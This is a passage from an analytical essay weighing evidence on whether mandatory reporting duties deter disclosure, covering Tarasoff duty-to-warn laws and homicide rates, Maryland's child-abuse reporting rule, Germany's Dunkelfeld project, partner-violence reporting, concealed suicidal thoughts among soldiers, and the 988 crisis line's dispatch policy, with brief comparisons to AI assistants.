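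Here *h* is homicides per 100,000 people, *m* is 1 if therapists have a mandatory duty and 0 if not, and *d* is 1 if the state has a discretionary rule and 0 if not. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana being more violent than Vermont, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes from year to year. The controls include unemployment, police spending, other crimes and a measure of crack cocaine use. α is then the approximate proportional change in the homicide rate when a state adopts a mandatory duty.

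Edwards estimated α at 0.058 when he counted a law from the year it passed, which is compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 12%. When he counted a law from its first full year, the estimate was 0.045, compatible with a rise of between 1% and 9%. He summarised the result as a 5% rise, or about four extra deaths per million people a year, and kept that figure when the *Journal of Law and Economics* published the study in 2014. A 2010 draft had put the rise at 9.5%, so the size of the estimated effect depends a good deal on how he set up the model.

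Some of Edwards's checks are persuasive. A duty to warn should matter most where the killer knows the victim, and when he left out killings by strangers, the estimate roughly doubled, to between 10% and 13%. The remaining killings make up about half of the total, so both estimates imply a similar number of extra deaths. If states had passed the laws in response to a wave of murders, we would expect homicides to have risen beforehand, but he found no significant rise in the two years before a law passed. The laws also had no clear relationship with car theft, larceny or robbery. Three of 30 coefficients reached the 10% significance level, the number expected by chance.

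He also argued that the laws should not affect manslaughter rates, because a killing that someone has discussed with a therapist is premeditated. Poddar's own final conviction, however, was for voluntary manslaughter. The manslaughter results are hard to use as a check because the main table repeats the homicide coefficients almost exactly, apparently through a copying error, and the second table's margins of error are too wide to rule out an effect of 5%.

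The timing of the laws is a bigger problem. Edwards lists 26 states that adopted a mandatory or probable duty between 1981 and 2003, and 18 of them did so between 1985 and 1991, while crack was driving up murders in many cities. The year effects remove the national rise in violence, but crack reached states at different times and with different force. Edwards had no good measure of crack, so he relied on drug-related deaths for most of the period and on federal cocaine arrests from 1993, after most of the laws had passed. His best defence is the robbery result, since crack should have raised robberies too.

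In the four states where courts had only signalled a duty, however, killings by non-strangers fell by 16% to 18%, and the coefficients are more than twice their standard errors. Four states are too few to show that signalling a duty saves lives, but the result does show how easily a few states with unusual crime histories can produce an apparently strong effect in these data.

Edwards's choice of controls may also distort his estimate. He controlled for each state's suicide rate to account for the population's mental health. But if duty-to-warn laws keep people out of treatment, they might also raise the suicide rate, and controlling for it would hide part of the harm. He studied that possibility separately in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013).

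Edwards's homicide results don't support his conclusion that states could reduce killings by making the duty discretionary. His estimate for discretionary rules is close to zero, but it is compatible with anything from a 10% fall to an 11% rise, a range that includes his estimate for mandatory duties.

### Silent patients or cautious therapists?

If the 5% is real, it is a net figure, since some warnings presumably save lives, though perhaps not many. *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim* interviewed 46 trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco, 22 of whom had issued a warning. In almost half the cases, the trainee could not reach the intended victim and told only a law enforcement agency. When trainees did reach the victim, nearly three-quarters already knew of the threat. Warnings are also uncommon. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect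 Statute* counted 337 notifications in San Francisco in the statute's first five years, or about 67 a year.

Patients' silence could explain the whole rise in homicides only if therapists had been preventing a large share of their patients' killings before the law. Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, patients committed 10 of every 100 killings before the law, and five extra killings would raise their number to 15. Even if every violent patient stopped disclosing, therapists would previously have had to prevent a third of the killings their patients would otherwise have committed. If only a quarter of those patients stopped, the share would have to be two-thirds. In 1993, Rosenhan and colleagues knew of no decent data on whether psychotherapy prevents violence at all.

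The extra killers are easier to account for if the law also keeps people out of treatment, because they can then come from a larger group. Some would be patients who stay away for fear of a report, as Clark predicted, and others would be people whom therapists refuse. In the 1987 survey, about 46% of therapists said they avoided counselling potentially dangerous patients, and 40% of those, or nearly one in five of all therapists surveyed, gave fear of *Tarasoff* liability as at least part of the reason. Many also mentioned the difficulty of the work or their own safety, so the law did not cause all of this avoidance, and some of the patients they turned away presumably found another therapist.

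Neither explanation easily accounts for how quickly the effect appeared. Edwards estimated a rise of about 5% in the first two years after adoption and about 6% afterwards, a negligible difference. Patients would surely need time to hear about a new law. Therapists might hear sooner, through their professional associations, but only 30% of those surveyed in 1987 were familiar with California's statute a year after it took effect, even though nearly all knew of the *Tarasoff* case. If the full effect came before most patients and therapists had heard of the law, it may have some other cause, such as local crime.

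Edwards acknowledges that his study cannot separate patients who conceal violent thoughts from therapists who decline to treat them. The share of the 5% due to patients' silence is therefore unknown and could be very small. The evidence that therapists became more cautious is somewhat better, because therapists were describing their own conduct, whereas they had to guess at their patients' motives. Some patients probably did hold back once they learned of the limits on confidentiality, since 60% of therapists thought they saw this happen. But none of these studies compared what patients said before and after a state changed its law. Treatment records might have separated the two explanations. If therapists were refusing violent people, fewer of those people would appear in the records. If patients were hiding their thoughts, the same people would keep coming, but their therapists would write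 down fewer threats.

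## What happened to disclosure of abuse when clinicians had to report it?

One clinic had counts of what its patients disclosed before and after Maryland began requiring therapists to report patients who admitted sexually abusing children. Studies of the duty to warn lacked such a comparison. Abusers have reason to fear a report because it can send them to prison. Victims of a violent partner also have reason to fear one, because it can enrage the partner, cost the family its income or bring in officials who take the children away.

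### A clinic before and after the law

Every American state has a child abuse reporting law. According to the column *Child Abuse Reporting Laws*, some states require reports only from professionals who have seen the abused child, while others require them however the professional learned of the abuse. Therapists who treat abusers may never meet the child, so whether they have to report their own patients can depend on the state.

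In 1988, Maryland began requiring therapists to report abuse that an adult patient disclosed having committed while in treatment. In 1989, it extended the duty to abuse committed before treatment. Berlin, Malin and Dean studied the effect at Johns Hopkins University's Sexual Disorders Clinic and published their results in 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*, an average of 21 patients a year disclosed abuse committed during treatment before the 1988 amendment, and none did afterward. About seven abusers a year had also referred themselves to the clinic, or 73 over ten years, but none did after the 1989 amendment.

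The first drop reflects patients withholding disclosures and the second reflects abusers avoiding treatment. Each followed the amendment that gave people a reason to do so. While clinicians had to report only abuse committed during treatment, a man could still seek help for earlier abuse without being reported. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop in self-referrals, because if abusers had kept referring themselves at random at the old rate, a year with no self-referrals would happen about once in 1,500 years.

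A therapist who heard an admission had to report it, so a patient who knew the law would have put *p*, the chance of a report, close to one. *V*, the value of a report to him, included the harm of prosecution. Few benefits of talking would outweigh that, which would explain why the effect was so complete.

Berlin concluded that fewer abused children are identified under such laws, because abusers no longer come forward. Before 1988, the clinic's patients made 21 disclosures a year, which therapists had no duty to report. Afterwards, therapists heard no disclosures that they could report. The law therefore gave the authorities no new cases from the clinic's patients. Therapists also no longer learned when a child was in danger, so they could not act on it in treatment.

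The study covers a single clinic and only two or three years under the new rules, with no comparison clinic in a state that kept its exemption. The therapists may also have contributed to the zeros. *Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law* (Peters, 1991) discusses a prominent Maryland psychiatrist who revealed deliberately getting around the reporting law. If therapists steer patients away from the subject or leave admissions out of their notes, recorded disclosures will fall even among patients who are willing to talk. A clinic could also lower the count by advising callers not to come. I would be surprised if these practices accounted for all of the zeros, but patients' silence is only one possible explanation.

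Some critics of these laws did not want an exemption for all patients. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at the University of Massachusetts, told the Los Angeles Times that the problem was statutes requiring reports of abuse from years ago, when the child may since have grown up or left the house. Virginia Weisz, a lawyer who taught psychiatrists about reporting, thought they paid too little attention to the victims. She wanted to keep the reports but have the authorities, who sometimes ordered an abuser out of the home or removed the child, give him credit for being in therapy. Her proposal would leave *p* unchanged but make *V* less severe.

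### Confidential treatment in Germany

Germany does not require medical professionals to report suspected child maltreatment, according to *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*. Therapists there must keep a patient's past abuse secret unless somebody is in acute danger. These rules allowed the Charité hospital in Berlin to start the Prevention Project Dunkelfeld in 2005, which offers anonymous treatment to people who are sexually attracted to children. *Dunkelfeld* ("dark field") is the German term for offences that never reach official records. The project advertises in the media, turns away anyone under investigation, and has grown into a network of 13 sites.

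The pilot study, *The German Dunkelfeld Project*, reports that 319 people came forward to express interest between 2005 and 2011. By the end of 2016 the programme had assessed 1,006, according to Beier, Nentzl and colleagues (2024) in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*. They followed up 56 men who had completed treatment. Before treatment, 26 of these men had sexually abused a child, but the justice system had known of only seven for such an offence. At least 19 had therefore entered therapy with a history of undetected abuse that Maryland's 1989 rule would have required a therapist to report.

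Men who are attracted to children may have reason to avoid an ordinary doctor even if they have never offended. In *Primary Health Professionals' Beliefs, Experiences, and Willingness to Treat Minor-Attracted Persons*, health workers read about a patient with this attraction. Once they learned that he worked in a school, their average intention to report him to the police rose above the midpoint of the scale, although nothing in the case suggested an offence.

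This evidence doesn't prove that confidentiality brought the German patients in, since the project also offered specialised treatment and advertised it widely. König (2025), in *The German ‘Dunkelfeld’ Approach*, questions whether anonymity is necessary, because every patient in a similar programme in Zurich gave personal details voluntarily. Beier, von Heyden and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the ‘Dunkelfeld’*, answer that Zurich was unrepresentative and that anonymity still matters for the first contact. The Zurich programme is evidence that some people can do without anonymity, but that doesn't mean they can do without confidentiality, because a patient may be willing to give his name to a therapist who is forbidden to pass it on.

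The treatment's effect is uncertain. In the pilot study, attitudes that excuse abuse weakened among 53 treated men and did not change among 22 on a waiting list, but the researchers had not assigned the men to the two groups at random. The later follow-up had no untreated group. After an average of six years, two of the 26 earlier abusers (7.7%) had abused a child again, though with so few men the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 24%. None of the other men reported abusing a child for the first time. Of the 46 who had used sexual abuse images of children before treatment, 41 had used them again, though often less severe ones.

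The men missing from the follow-up may have done worse. Of the 126 who completed treatment, 70 did not take part, mostly because the programme had no valid contact details for them or had treated them too recently. König points out that people who disengage from treatment are more likely to reoffend, and that researchers cannot check criminal records because the men are anonymous. He also suspects that treatment may make some low-risk men more dangerous. Beier and colleagues reply that official records miss most of these offences, so researchers have to ask the men themselves. An outside evaluation that includes a randomised trial was due to run until June 2026, according to a Bundestag paper.

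The two men who abused again also show that confidentiality can guarantee little. One reported abusing his daughter before and during treatment, and his girlfriend's eight-year-old son afterwards. The other had hidden from the programme that he was on probation for child sexual abuse. German law lets a therapist break confidentiality when a child is in acute danger, but a therapist who doesn't know the patient's name can't tell the police much.

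### What victims of partner violence fear

Most American states require health workers to report injuries from partner violence, and only four of those states let the patient refuse, according to *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019). Most states also treat a child's exposure to such violence as harm to the child, so a woman who tells a nurse that her husband hits her may prompt an investigation of her own parenting. One survivor said officials had removed her children and "charged me with allowing domestic violence to happen to me".

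In 1996, Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed 1,218 women in 12 emergency departments in California and Pennsylvania. Only California required doctors to report domestic violence injuries to the police. About 12% of the women had been abused by a partner or former partner in the past year. UCSF (2001), the university behind the study, reported that 44.3% of the abused women did not support mandatory reporting. Among the other women, 29.3% opposed it.

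Most of the abused women who opposed the law still wanted doctors to tell the police if the patient consented. Of all abused women, 55.7% supported the law, 36.4% wanted doctors to report only with the patient's consent, and 7.9% thought doctors should never report. So 92% accepted a police report in at least some circumstances, but they disagreed about who should decide. Women who were still seeing or living with a partner were more likely to oppose the law, and so were those who did not speak English.

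These were opinions from women who had gone to hospital, whereas Lippy and colleagues asked people what they had done. In spring 2015, 2,462 adults seeking help for themselves filled in a short survey while waiting for an adviser on the National Domestic Violence Hotline's chat service. Thirty-five per cent said they had at some time not asked someone for help because they feared the person would legally have to report them.

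Asked in the survey whom they had been afraid to talk to, about 29% named a friend or relative and 27.5% named a health professional. Only 18 states and Puerto Rico require all adults to report suspected child abuse, so some of these people probably feared a duty that their friend or relative did not have. Almost a fifth said they had turned to nobody. The most common fear was that the partner would go to jail, which might lead to lost income or revenge. Mothers also feared losing their children. Among trans and gender non-conforming respondents, 56% had held back, compared with 37% of other women and 22% of other men, but the first group numbered only a few dozen.

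The survey also covered 341 people whose listener had warned them about the duty to report before they had said everything. Of these, 61% changed what they told the listener. Among those who changed course, about a third left things out or misrepresented them, another 23% stopped seeking help from that person or from anyone, and 2.5% told everything in order to trigger a report. Part of this effect is intentional, because some listeners give the warning so that they will not have to report.

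Roughly 200 respondents said someone had reported what they disclosed. Of these, 51.2% said the report made their situation much worse, and 1.8% said it made it much better. In all, about 17% saw some improvement. Several described partners who became more violent after the police came, and one said her partner spent a night in jail and was home the next day.

These results are grim, but the sample probably makes them look worse than they are, because people whose abuse ended after a report have little reason to contact a hotline years later. The survey also misses people who tell nobody, since they don't contact hotlines either, and it has no comparison group from places without a reporting law. It is good evidence that reporting duties keep some victims from disclosing abuse, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many.

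### Victims who want someone to report

Some victims would rather have a doctor report the abuse than report it themselves. Colorado passed a mandatory reporting law for domestic violence in 1995, and researchers there asked 577 patients how it would affect them. Twenty-seven per cent said the law would make them more likely to seek medical care, and 12% said it would make them less likely to seek care for an injury from domestic violence. Women recruited because they were at risk gave answers similar to those of emergency patients.

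Colorado patients' predictions of their own behaviour suggest that the state's law would bring more people into care than it kept out, but only 55% of these patients had known about the law. The hotline users were describing help they had already gone without. Colorado's figures are the better guide to how ordinary patients respond, while the hotline's are more informative about people in serious trouble.

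People can also support a reporting law and still avoid the services it covers. In a survey of abuse survivors in Kentucky, described by Lippy and colleagues, few opposed mandatory reporting outright, but nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a domestic violence shelter if they had known it would report them. Coulter and Chez described the same tension in the title of a 1997 paper, "Domestic violence victims support mandatory reporting: For others". Asking victims only whether they approve of a law will therefore miss some of the people the law deters.

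### Why reports can rise while disclosures fall

Mandatory reporting has a better record when professionals notice the abuse themselves. Western Australia introduced a duty to report suspected child sexual abuse on 1 January 2009, according to Mandate Now, a British group that campaigns for such laws. Ben Mathews, Xing Ju Lee and Rosana Norman tracked reports there over seven years and found that reports and confirmed cases rose after the law. Mathews, Bromfield and Walsh (2020) reviewed the wider research and concluded that these laws help identify sexually abused children both at first and over the long term.

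*Reports of child sexual abuse of boys and girls* (Mathews, Bromfield and colleagues, 2017) found that over 20 years in the state of Victoria, the number of reports that led to a confirmed case, a finding of harm or a referral to services rose twelve-fold for boys and nearly five-fold for girls. Police and other professionals with a duty to report accounted for most of the increase in reports. The law doesn't fully explain these results, because most of the rise in confirmed harm came between 2009 and 2012, when social and political pressures and changes within agencies also played a part. Still, the outcomes suggest that the additional reports were not entirely baseless.

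These results do not contradict Maryland's. Professionals learn of abuse in two ways: they see signs of it, or someone tells them. Let *S* be the number of cases they see for themselves, *D* the number that an abuser or a victim discloses to them, and *q* the share of known cases that they report. Then

reports = *q*(*S* + *D*)

A reporting law raises *q*, because professionals who used to keep quiet now have to act. It may lower *D*, but it has no direct effect on *S*, since a bruise is visible whatever the law requires. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

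| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Cases professionals see for themselves | 100 | 100 |
| Cases someone discloses to them | 40 | 8 |
| Share of known cases they report | 25% | 75% |
| Reports | 35 | 81 |

Reports more than double, even though four out of five people who used to disclose no longer do. A government that counts only reports would call the law a success, and the law would help many children. Whether the additional reports justify the lost disclosures depends on what happens in the other 32 cases, which professionals no longer hear about.

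At the Maryland clinic, *S* was close to zero because therapists who treat abusers learn about the children from the abusers. Once *D* fell to zero, no value of *q* could produce a report. AI assistants are in much the same position, since they depend largely on what users type. *Mandatory Reporting of Child Sexual Abuse in WA*, from the Government of Western Australia, now includes teachers, nurses, psychologists and ministers of religion among the professionals who must report. Ministers are more likely than teachers to depend on what people tell them, since a teacher may notice that a child has changed.

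Professionals also miss most abuse. *Mandated or Voluntary Treatment of Men Who Committed Child Sexual Abuse* cites a meta-analysis in which 12.7% of people reported childhood sexual abuse when researchers asked them directly. Studies that relied on professionals and case files found a rate of 0.4%. Differences in method explain some of that gap, but many cases may still go undiscovered unless the abuser or the victim speaks.

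California made health workers report domestic violence injuries from 1994. *Failure of the Mandatory Domestic Violence Reporting Law* (Sachs, Peek and colleagues, 1998) found no increase in referrals from medical facilities to the Los Angeles sheriff. This doesn't show whether the law deterred patients from disclosing abuse. Doctors may have ignored the law, in which case patients had little to fear from it. Or doctors may have reported more of the cases they knew about while more patients stayed at home or blamed their injuries on a fall, keeping the total flat.

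## Do suicidal people hide their thoughts for fear of police or hospital?

Many suicidal people hide their thoughts, and fear of police or hospital is only one of their reasons. In one US army brigade, soldiers were about four times as likely to report suicidal thoughts on an anonymous form as on an official one. Besides fear, patients mention shame, a wish to spare others and doubt that anyone can help. Most studies group police and hospitals with other consequences of telling, so it is hard to know how much of the silence is due to them.

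### Why patients deny suicidal thoughts

Freedenthal's essay on Speaking of Suicide cites a study in which 48% of American adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden those thoughts from a therapist or physician. She also cites research in which two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last week.

Some of those denials may have been true. For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, Richards and colleagues searched the Washington State records of Kaiser Permanente, a health system, for patients who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a clinic questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. They found 42 and interviewed 26. Many said they were not suicidal when they filled in the form. Ten had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several described an unplanned attempt after heavy drinking. One man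 said he never had days of feeling suicidal, because he acted as soon as the feeling came. A promise of confidentiality would not have changed the answers of patients who had no suicidal thoughts to disclose at the clinic.

Other patients had suicidal thoughts and hid them. One pictured handcuffs and sirens, and didn't know whether the therapist would call his wife. Another did not want people watching her closely or taking away her privileges, which she said had happened when she spoke up before. Patients also said they were embarrassed, didn't want to worry others, or wanted their doctors to feel they were helping. One woman expected her doctors to blame everything on her drinking. The study doesn't report how many people gave hospital as a reason, and with only 26 people, a percentage would mean little.

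Blanchard and Farber's *It is never okay to talk about suicide* surveyed 66 therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts. Fear of practical consequences was the most common reason, given by 70%, though not all of them feared hospitalisation. Shame and embarrassment came second. Nearly half of the 66 said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. Some expected a therapist to hospitalise them even for mild suicidal thoughts.

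If nearly half of all people who hide suicidal thoughts do so for fear of hospital, as these clients did, and Freedenthal's 48% is right, then that fear keeps almost a quarter of adults who have considered suicide from disclosing it. This estimate is very rough because it combines two different samples. People may also find it easier to write about an outside threat than about shame. In *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness*, a study of people who had talked to a family doctor about suicide, patients described shame and trouble finding words, which a change in reporting rules would not remove.

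A clinic may not notice that a patient is hiding suicidal thoughts. *When the clinician becomes the manager* argues that patients who expect coercion may stay in treatment, complete a safety plan and seem cooperative while hiding their intent, though its main evidence for why patients do this is the same survey of 66 clients.

### The same question with and without a name

Comparing what people write under different conditions avoids relying on their own account of their motives. American soldiers leaving Iraq had to fill in a health form that went into their medical records, and a clinician then examined them and could refer them for treatment. In 2008 Christopher Warner and colleagues invited 2,500 members of one brigade to complete an anonymous survey as well, and 1,712 did. Both forms contained the same question about suicidal thoughts. According to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain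 From Revealing MH Problems*, 1.2% reported such thoughts on the official form and 4.7% on the anonymous one. For depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the figures were 4.2% and 12.1%. The gap was smaller for worries about conflict with a spouse or relatives, at 5.4% and 8.6%, perhaps because admitting to a bad marriage seemed less likely to harm a career.

This is the cleanest evidence on withholding in this field because the official screening and the anonymous survey used the same wording in the same brigade at the same time. Its main weakness is that soldiers volunteered for the anonymous survey, so troubled soldiers may have been more likely to take part. But that can't explain the whole gap. About 80 soldiers reported suicidal thoughts anonymously, compared with about 42 of the 3,502 soldiers (1.2%) in the official screening. Even if none of the soldiers who skipped the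 anonymous survey had suicidal thoughts, the true rate in the brigade would have been 2.3%, almost twice the official figure.

The soldiers worried about their careers and what their superiors and comrades would think, more than about the police. Many also believed a bad result would delay their return home, although this was never official policy. Among those who screened positive for depression or PTSD on the anonymous survey, only 20.3% said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form. But the rate of positive screens on the official form was about a third of the anonymous rate, so far more than a fifth probably held back. Asking people whether they would withhold seems to underestimate how many do.

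A later study, *Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening*, avoided the problem of volunteers by comparing the same soldiers' answers on three forms. On an anonymous questionnaire, 5.1% reported suicidal thoughts. That fell to 3.0% on a second questionnaire linked to their health assessment, and to 0.9% on the official assessment itself. About half of the drop came with the link to a health record and half with the official form. However, the official form may have worded its question differently, a problem Warner's design avoids. More than half of the soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts anonymously had told nobody about them.

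*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) tested the threat of referral more directly. In the study, 789 members of the National Guard, the US military reserve, completed two measures of current suicidal thoughts. They knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to on-site mental health staff, and that those staff would not see their answers to the other.

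| Comparison | Reported suicidal thoughts when answers stayed private | Reported them when answers could have consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's brigade, official form | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Later army study, linked questionnaire | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Later army study, official form | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| National Guard, possible referral | 9.4% | 6.0% |

The published percentages from the National Guard study imply that about 74 people disclosed on the private measure and 47 on the one that could lead to referral, but only about 29 disclosed on both. So roughly 45 people disclosed only on the private measure, and 18 only on the other. Some of the 18 may have wanted a referral. Others may have answered inconsistently, because the two measures differed and the researchers did not vary their order. On balance, 27 fewer people disclosed on the measure that could lead to referral, a drop of about a third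 from the private measure.

Asking for people's names seems to affect their answers less when those answers can't lead to any action. *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 611 British personnel in Iraq in which every other questionnaire asked for a name and address. Researchers told both groups that commanders would not see the answers and that nobody would be referred for care. Symptoms of common mental disorders appeared in 18.1% of the named group and 22.9% of the anonymous group, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates of probable PTSD did differ, at 1.7% and 4.8%, but these represent only five and fifteen people. The survey did not ask about suicide.

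A mild form of escalation can also prompt people to withhold. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, participants repeatedly rated their suicidal thoughts in short surveys, and a high rating led a researcher to check in with them. Of the 81 people who later recalled having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 said they had understated or hidden them. The share who had understated them was highest, at 64.7%, among those who had completed two or more check-ins. They may have learned how to avoid another one, or they may have had more suicidal thoughts to understate. The study had no comparison group without check-ins, so it can't show how many would otherwise have told the truth. Still, its process of an automatic flag followed by a call from a stranger is closer to what AI companies do than anything that happens in a therapist's office.

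### What a crisis line does when a caller refuses help

Crisis lines show how a rule on sending help works in practice. The main American line, 988, connects people with more than 200 local centres by phone, text or chat. Its safety policy, adopted in December 2022, requires counsellors to ask everyone who makes contact about suicide (988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, 2022). If someone seems likely to attempt suicide in the very near future, the counsellor must first try to agree with them on the least invasive way to keep them safe, such as a safety plan.

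If a person contacting 988 still cannot or will not protect herself, or has already begun an attempt, the counsellor must request emergency services, with or without her consent. The policy calls this a last resort. A supervisor must review every such request afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. So 988 requires counsellors to request emergency services only in narrow circumstances, although whether those circumstances apply depends on the counsellor's judgement of what will happen next.

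Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the network, has long said that fewer than 2% of calls lead to emergency services. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) gives the figures behind this claim. Between late 2019 and 2023, the main group of reporting centres answered almost two million calls and sent emergency services in 2.0% of cases, including those where the caller agreed. Centres recorded 16,402 dispatches without consent, or about one in every 120 calls, and in some other cases responders could not find the caller.

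The 2% figure is accurate as an average, but it offers little reassurance to suicidal callers, who face a much higher chance and are the people the line most needs to reach. In an older study that Drapeau describes, counsellors contacted emergency services for 12.6% of 1,085 callers who were at some risk of suicide. Among callers judged to be at imminent risk, the recent figures suggest that about a quarter had emergency services sent without their consent, and another quarter agreed to it. The chance of a report, *p*, is below 1% for someone who calls about loneliness and perhaps 25% for someone who says she will kill herself tonight.

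These rates are uncertain. Centres count dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some dispatches may have involved callers outside the imminent-risk group, which would make the estimate of a quarter too high. By the end of the period, only 20 centres in the main group were still reporting, down from 92. Practice also varies between centres. In a 2007 sample of four, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%, so a caller's chance of a visit may have depended heavily on which centre answered.

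Contacting emergency services can bring an ambulance rather than police. In NRI's survey of state mental health agencies, *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025), a median of 1% of crisis-centre contacts led to a police dispatch.

### Does fear of police keep people from calling?

About half of Americans say the police would be a concern if they contacted 988. NAMI/Ipsos' *Summer 2026 988 Spotlight* (2026) polled 2,046 adults in June 2026 and asked them about several possible worries. It found that 52% were concerned that police might come, 48% that they might be forced to go to hospital, and 42% that they might end up in jail. More, 54%, worried about a bill they couldn't pay, although 988 is free. Some of these answers probably reflect vague unease prompted by the question, and people who say they are concerned might call anyway.

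Suicidal people are less willing than others to use 988, the US suicide and crisis line. Ueda, Heflin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, surveyed 1,894 Americans aged 18 to 50 in early 2024. Of those who had thought about killing themselves in the past year, 58.1% said they would probably use 988 in a crisis, compared with 73.8% of the others. After adjustment for age, depression, money worries and other differences, their odds of being willing were about half as high. Those who had thought about suicide were also more likely to worry about the police.

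The study did not test whether fear of the police explains the reluctance. Suicidal people may also be less willing because they have lost hope or don't want anyone to stop them. The question about willingness also covered a crisis in someone else's life, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

Better publicity for 988 may not reduce the fear of police or hospital much. Ueda and colleagues found that people who had heard of 988 worried less about jail and bills than people who hadn't, but just as much about police and hospital. They describe police involvement as extremely rare and recommend correcting misconceptions. But for someone at imminent risk, the worry isn't really a misconception, and telling her it is would mislead her.

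Groups that are more wary of 988 may still use it more. In the NAMI/Ipsos poll, 69% of LGBTQ+ respondents worried about the police, compared with 49% of others, yet 11% of them had contacted 988 for themselves, compared with 5% of others. The LGBTQ+ group numbered only 166, but Aubel, Lund and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern from a larger national survey in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*. In 2023, 22% of people in serious distress said they would very likely use the line, compared with 26% of people with no distress. But 6% of those in serious distress had already used it for themselves, compared with 0.2% of those with no distress.

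The obvious explanation is that people in serious trouble have both more to fear from a crisis line and more reason to call one. Comparing groups therefore can't show how many people fear keeps from calling. The total number of contacts can't show this either. *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026) reports that contacts rose by 11.5% in the year to early 2026. But someone who is afraid of the police can still call, accept comfort and answer no when the counsellor asks about suicide, and that call would count as a successful contact.

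Aubel and colleagues' own survey of 250 Californians suggests that people care a good deal about who responds when they contact 988. When asked what mattered in deciding whether to contact the line, about 71% said it was very important that mental health professionals would go to the scene if someone was at imminent risk, and 62% said it was very important that the person would not go to jail. People were more divided about forced hospital treatment, and 18% said that avoiding it was not at all important. This was a convenience sample of the general public, so it doesn't show what suicidal people want. But it suggests that sending a nurse instead of a police officer could reduce the deterrent effect of a dispatch rule, even if counsellors sent someone just as often.

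### When someone comes anyway

Crisis lines adopted rules on sending help partly because counsellors had failed to send it. Drapeau describes a study in which researchers listened in on calls to an earlier American network in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 callers in the middle of a suicide attempt. Counsellors sent emergency services to six of them, and eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor took no step to start a rescue. In a 2012 study of the network that became 988, counsellors sent help in 77% of attempts in progress, and in 47% of them they did so without the caller's agreement.

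For these callers the argument for overriding consent is very strong. Someone who has swallowed a lethal dose may pass out before she can change her mind, and some callers are surely alive because a counsellor sent an ambulance they had refused. The argument is weaker for a caller who has not begun an attempt, because the counsellor has to predict what she will do. Drapeau quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who called any prediction of imminent suicide "illusory" because the risk can change from minute to minute. A rule that let counsellors override consent only during an attempt would keep most of the clear rescues and give other callers less to fear, though it would miss some people who were about to act.

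No one knows how many lives these dispatches save. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, call centres lack meaningful data on what happens to people after they make contact. Even with such data, a simple comparison of callers who were sent help with those who weren't would be biased against dispatch. Counsellors send help to the callers in most danger, so a larger share of them might later die even if every dispatch did some good. The same problem affects any comparison of patients committed to hospital with patients sent home.

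988 appears to do a great deal of good even though it sometimes sends help without consent. Pew Charitable Trusts cites a study that found 4,372 fewer suicides than expected among people aged 15 to 34 between July 2022 and December 2024, a difference of 11%. The difference was larger in the ten states where calls to the line had grown most. In a separate survey of 437 callers, 88% said the call had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Neither result shows whether sending help without consent contributed to these benefits, or whether the line would have reached more people without it.

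The evidence of harm is mostly individual accounts. One patient Richards and colleagues interviewed was still paying for an ambulance from an involuntary admission. Another woke from a coma after a suicide attempt to learn that the hospital had lost his wallet and identity papers, and said that somebody more depressed might have given up at that point. Everyone interviewed had recently attempted suicide, so the study would have missed people whom a hospital stay had helped permanently.

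A police visit can also be dangerous. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* cites data in which 21% of people who died in incidents involving the police showed signs of mental illness or a substance use disorder. Legha (2024), in *Reconsidering calling 911*, argues that frightening encounters with police keep people from seeking care later. If she is right, sending police can deter disclosure both among people who fear a visit and among people who have been through one.

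Some crisis lines promise not to send anyone without the caller's consent. The best-known American example is Trans Lifeline, which trans people run for other trans people. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws mainly on the experiences of people who have sought help, and calls for an end to all interventions without consent. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, describes a survey of hotline users in which 20 of 43 named police intervention or violence as a risk of calling, more than named any other risk. Respondents ranked confidentiality as the most important feature of a hotline.

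That is a tiny sample, and people who distrust the police are more likely to choose such a line. The promise should help them speak openly, but when a caller has taken an overdose and refuses an ambulance, the counsellor can only try to persuade them. To find out which rule saves more lives, researchers would have to follow up similar callers to both kinds of line.

OpenAI says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, a policy closer to Trans Lifeline's than to 988's. But an American user who tells ChatGPT she is suicidal and follows its advice to call 988 reaches a hotline that sometimes must send emergency services against her wishes.

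## Do teenagers hold back when parents or schools may be told?

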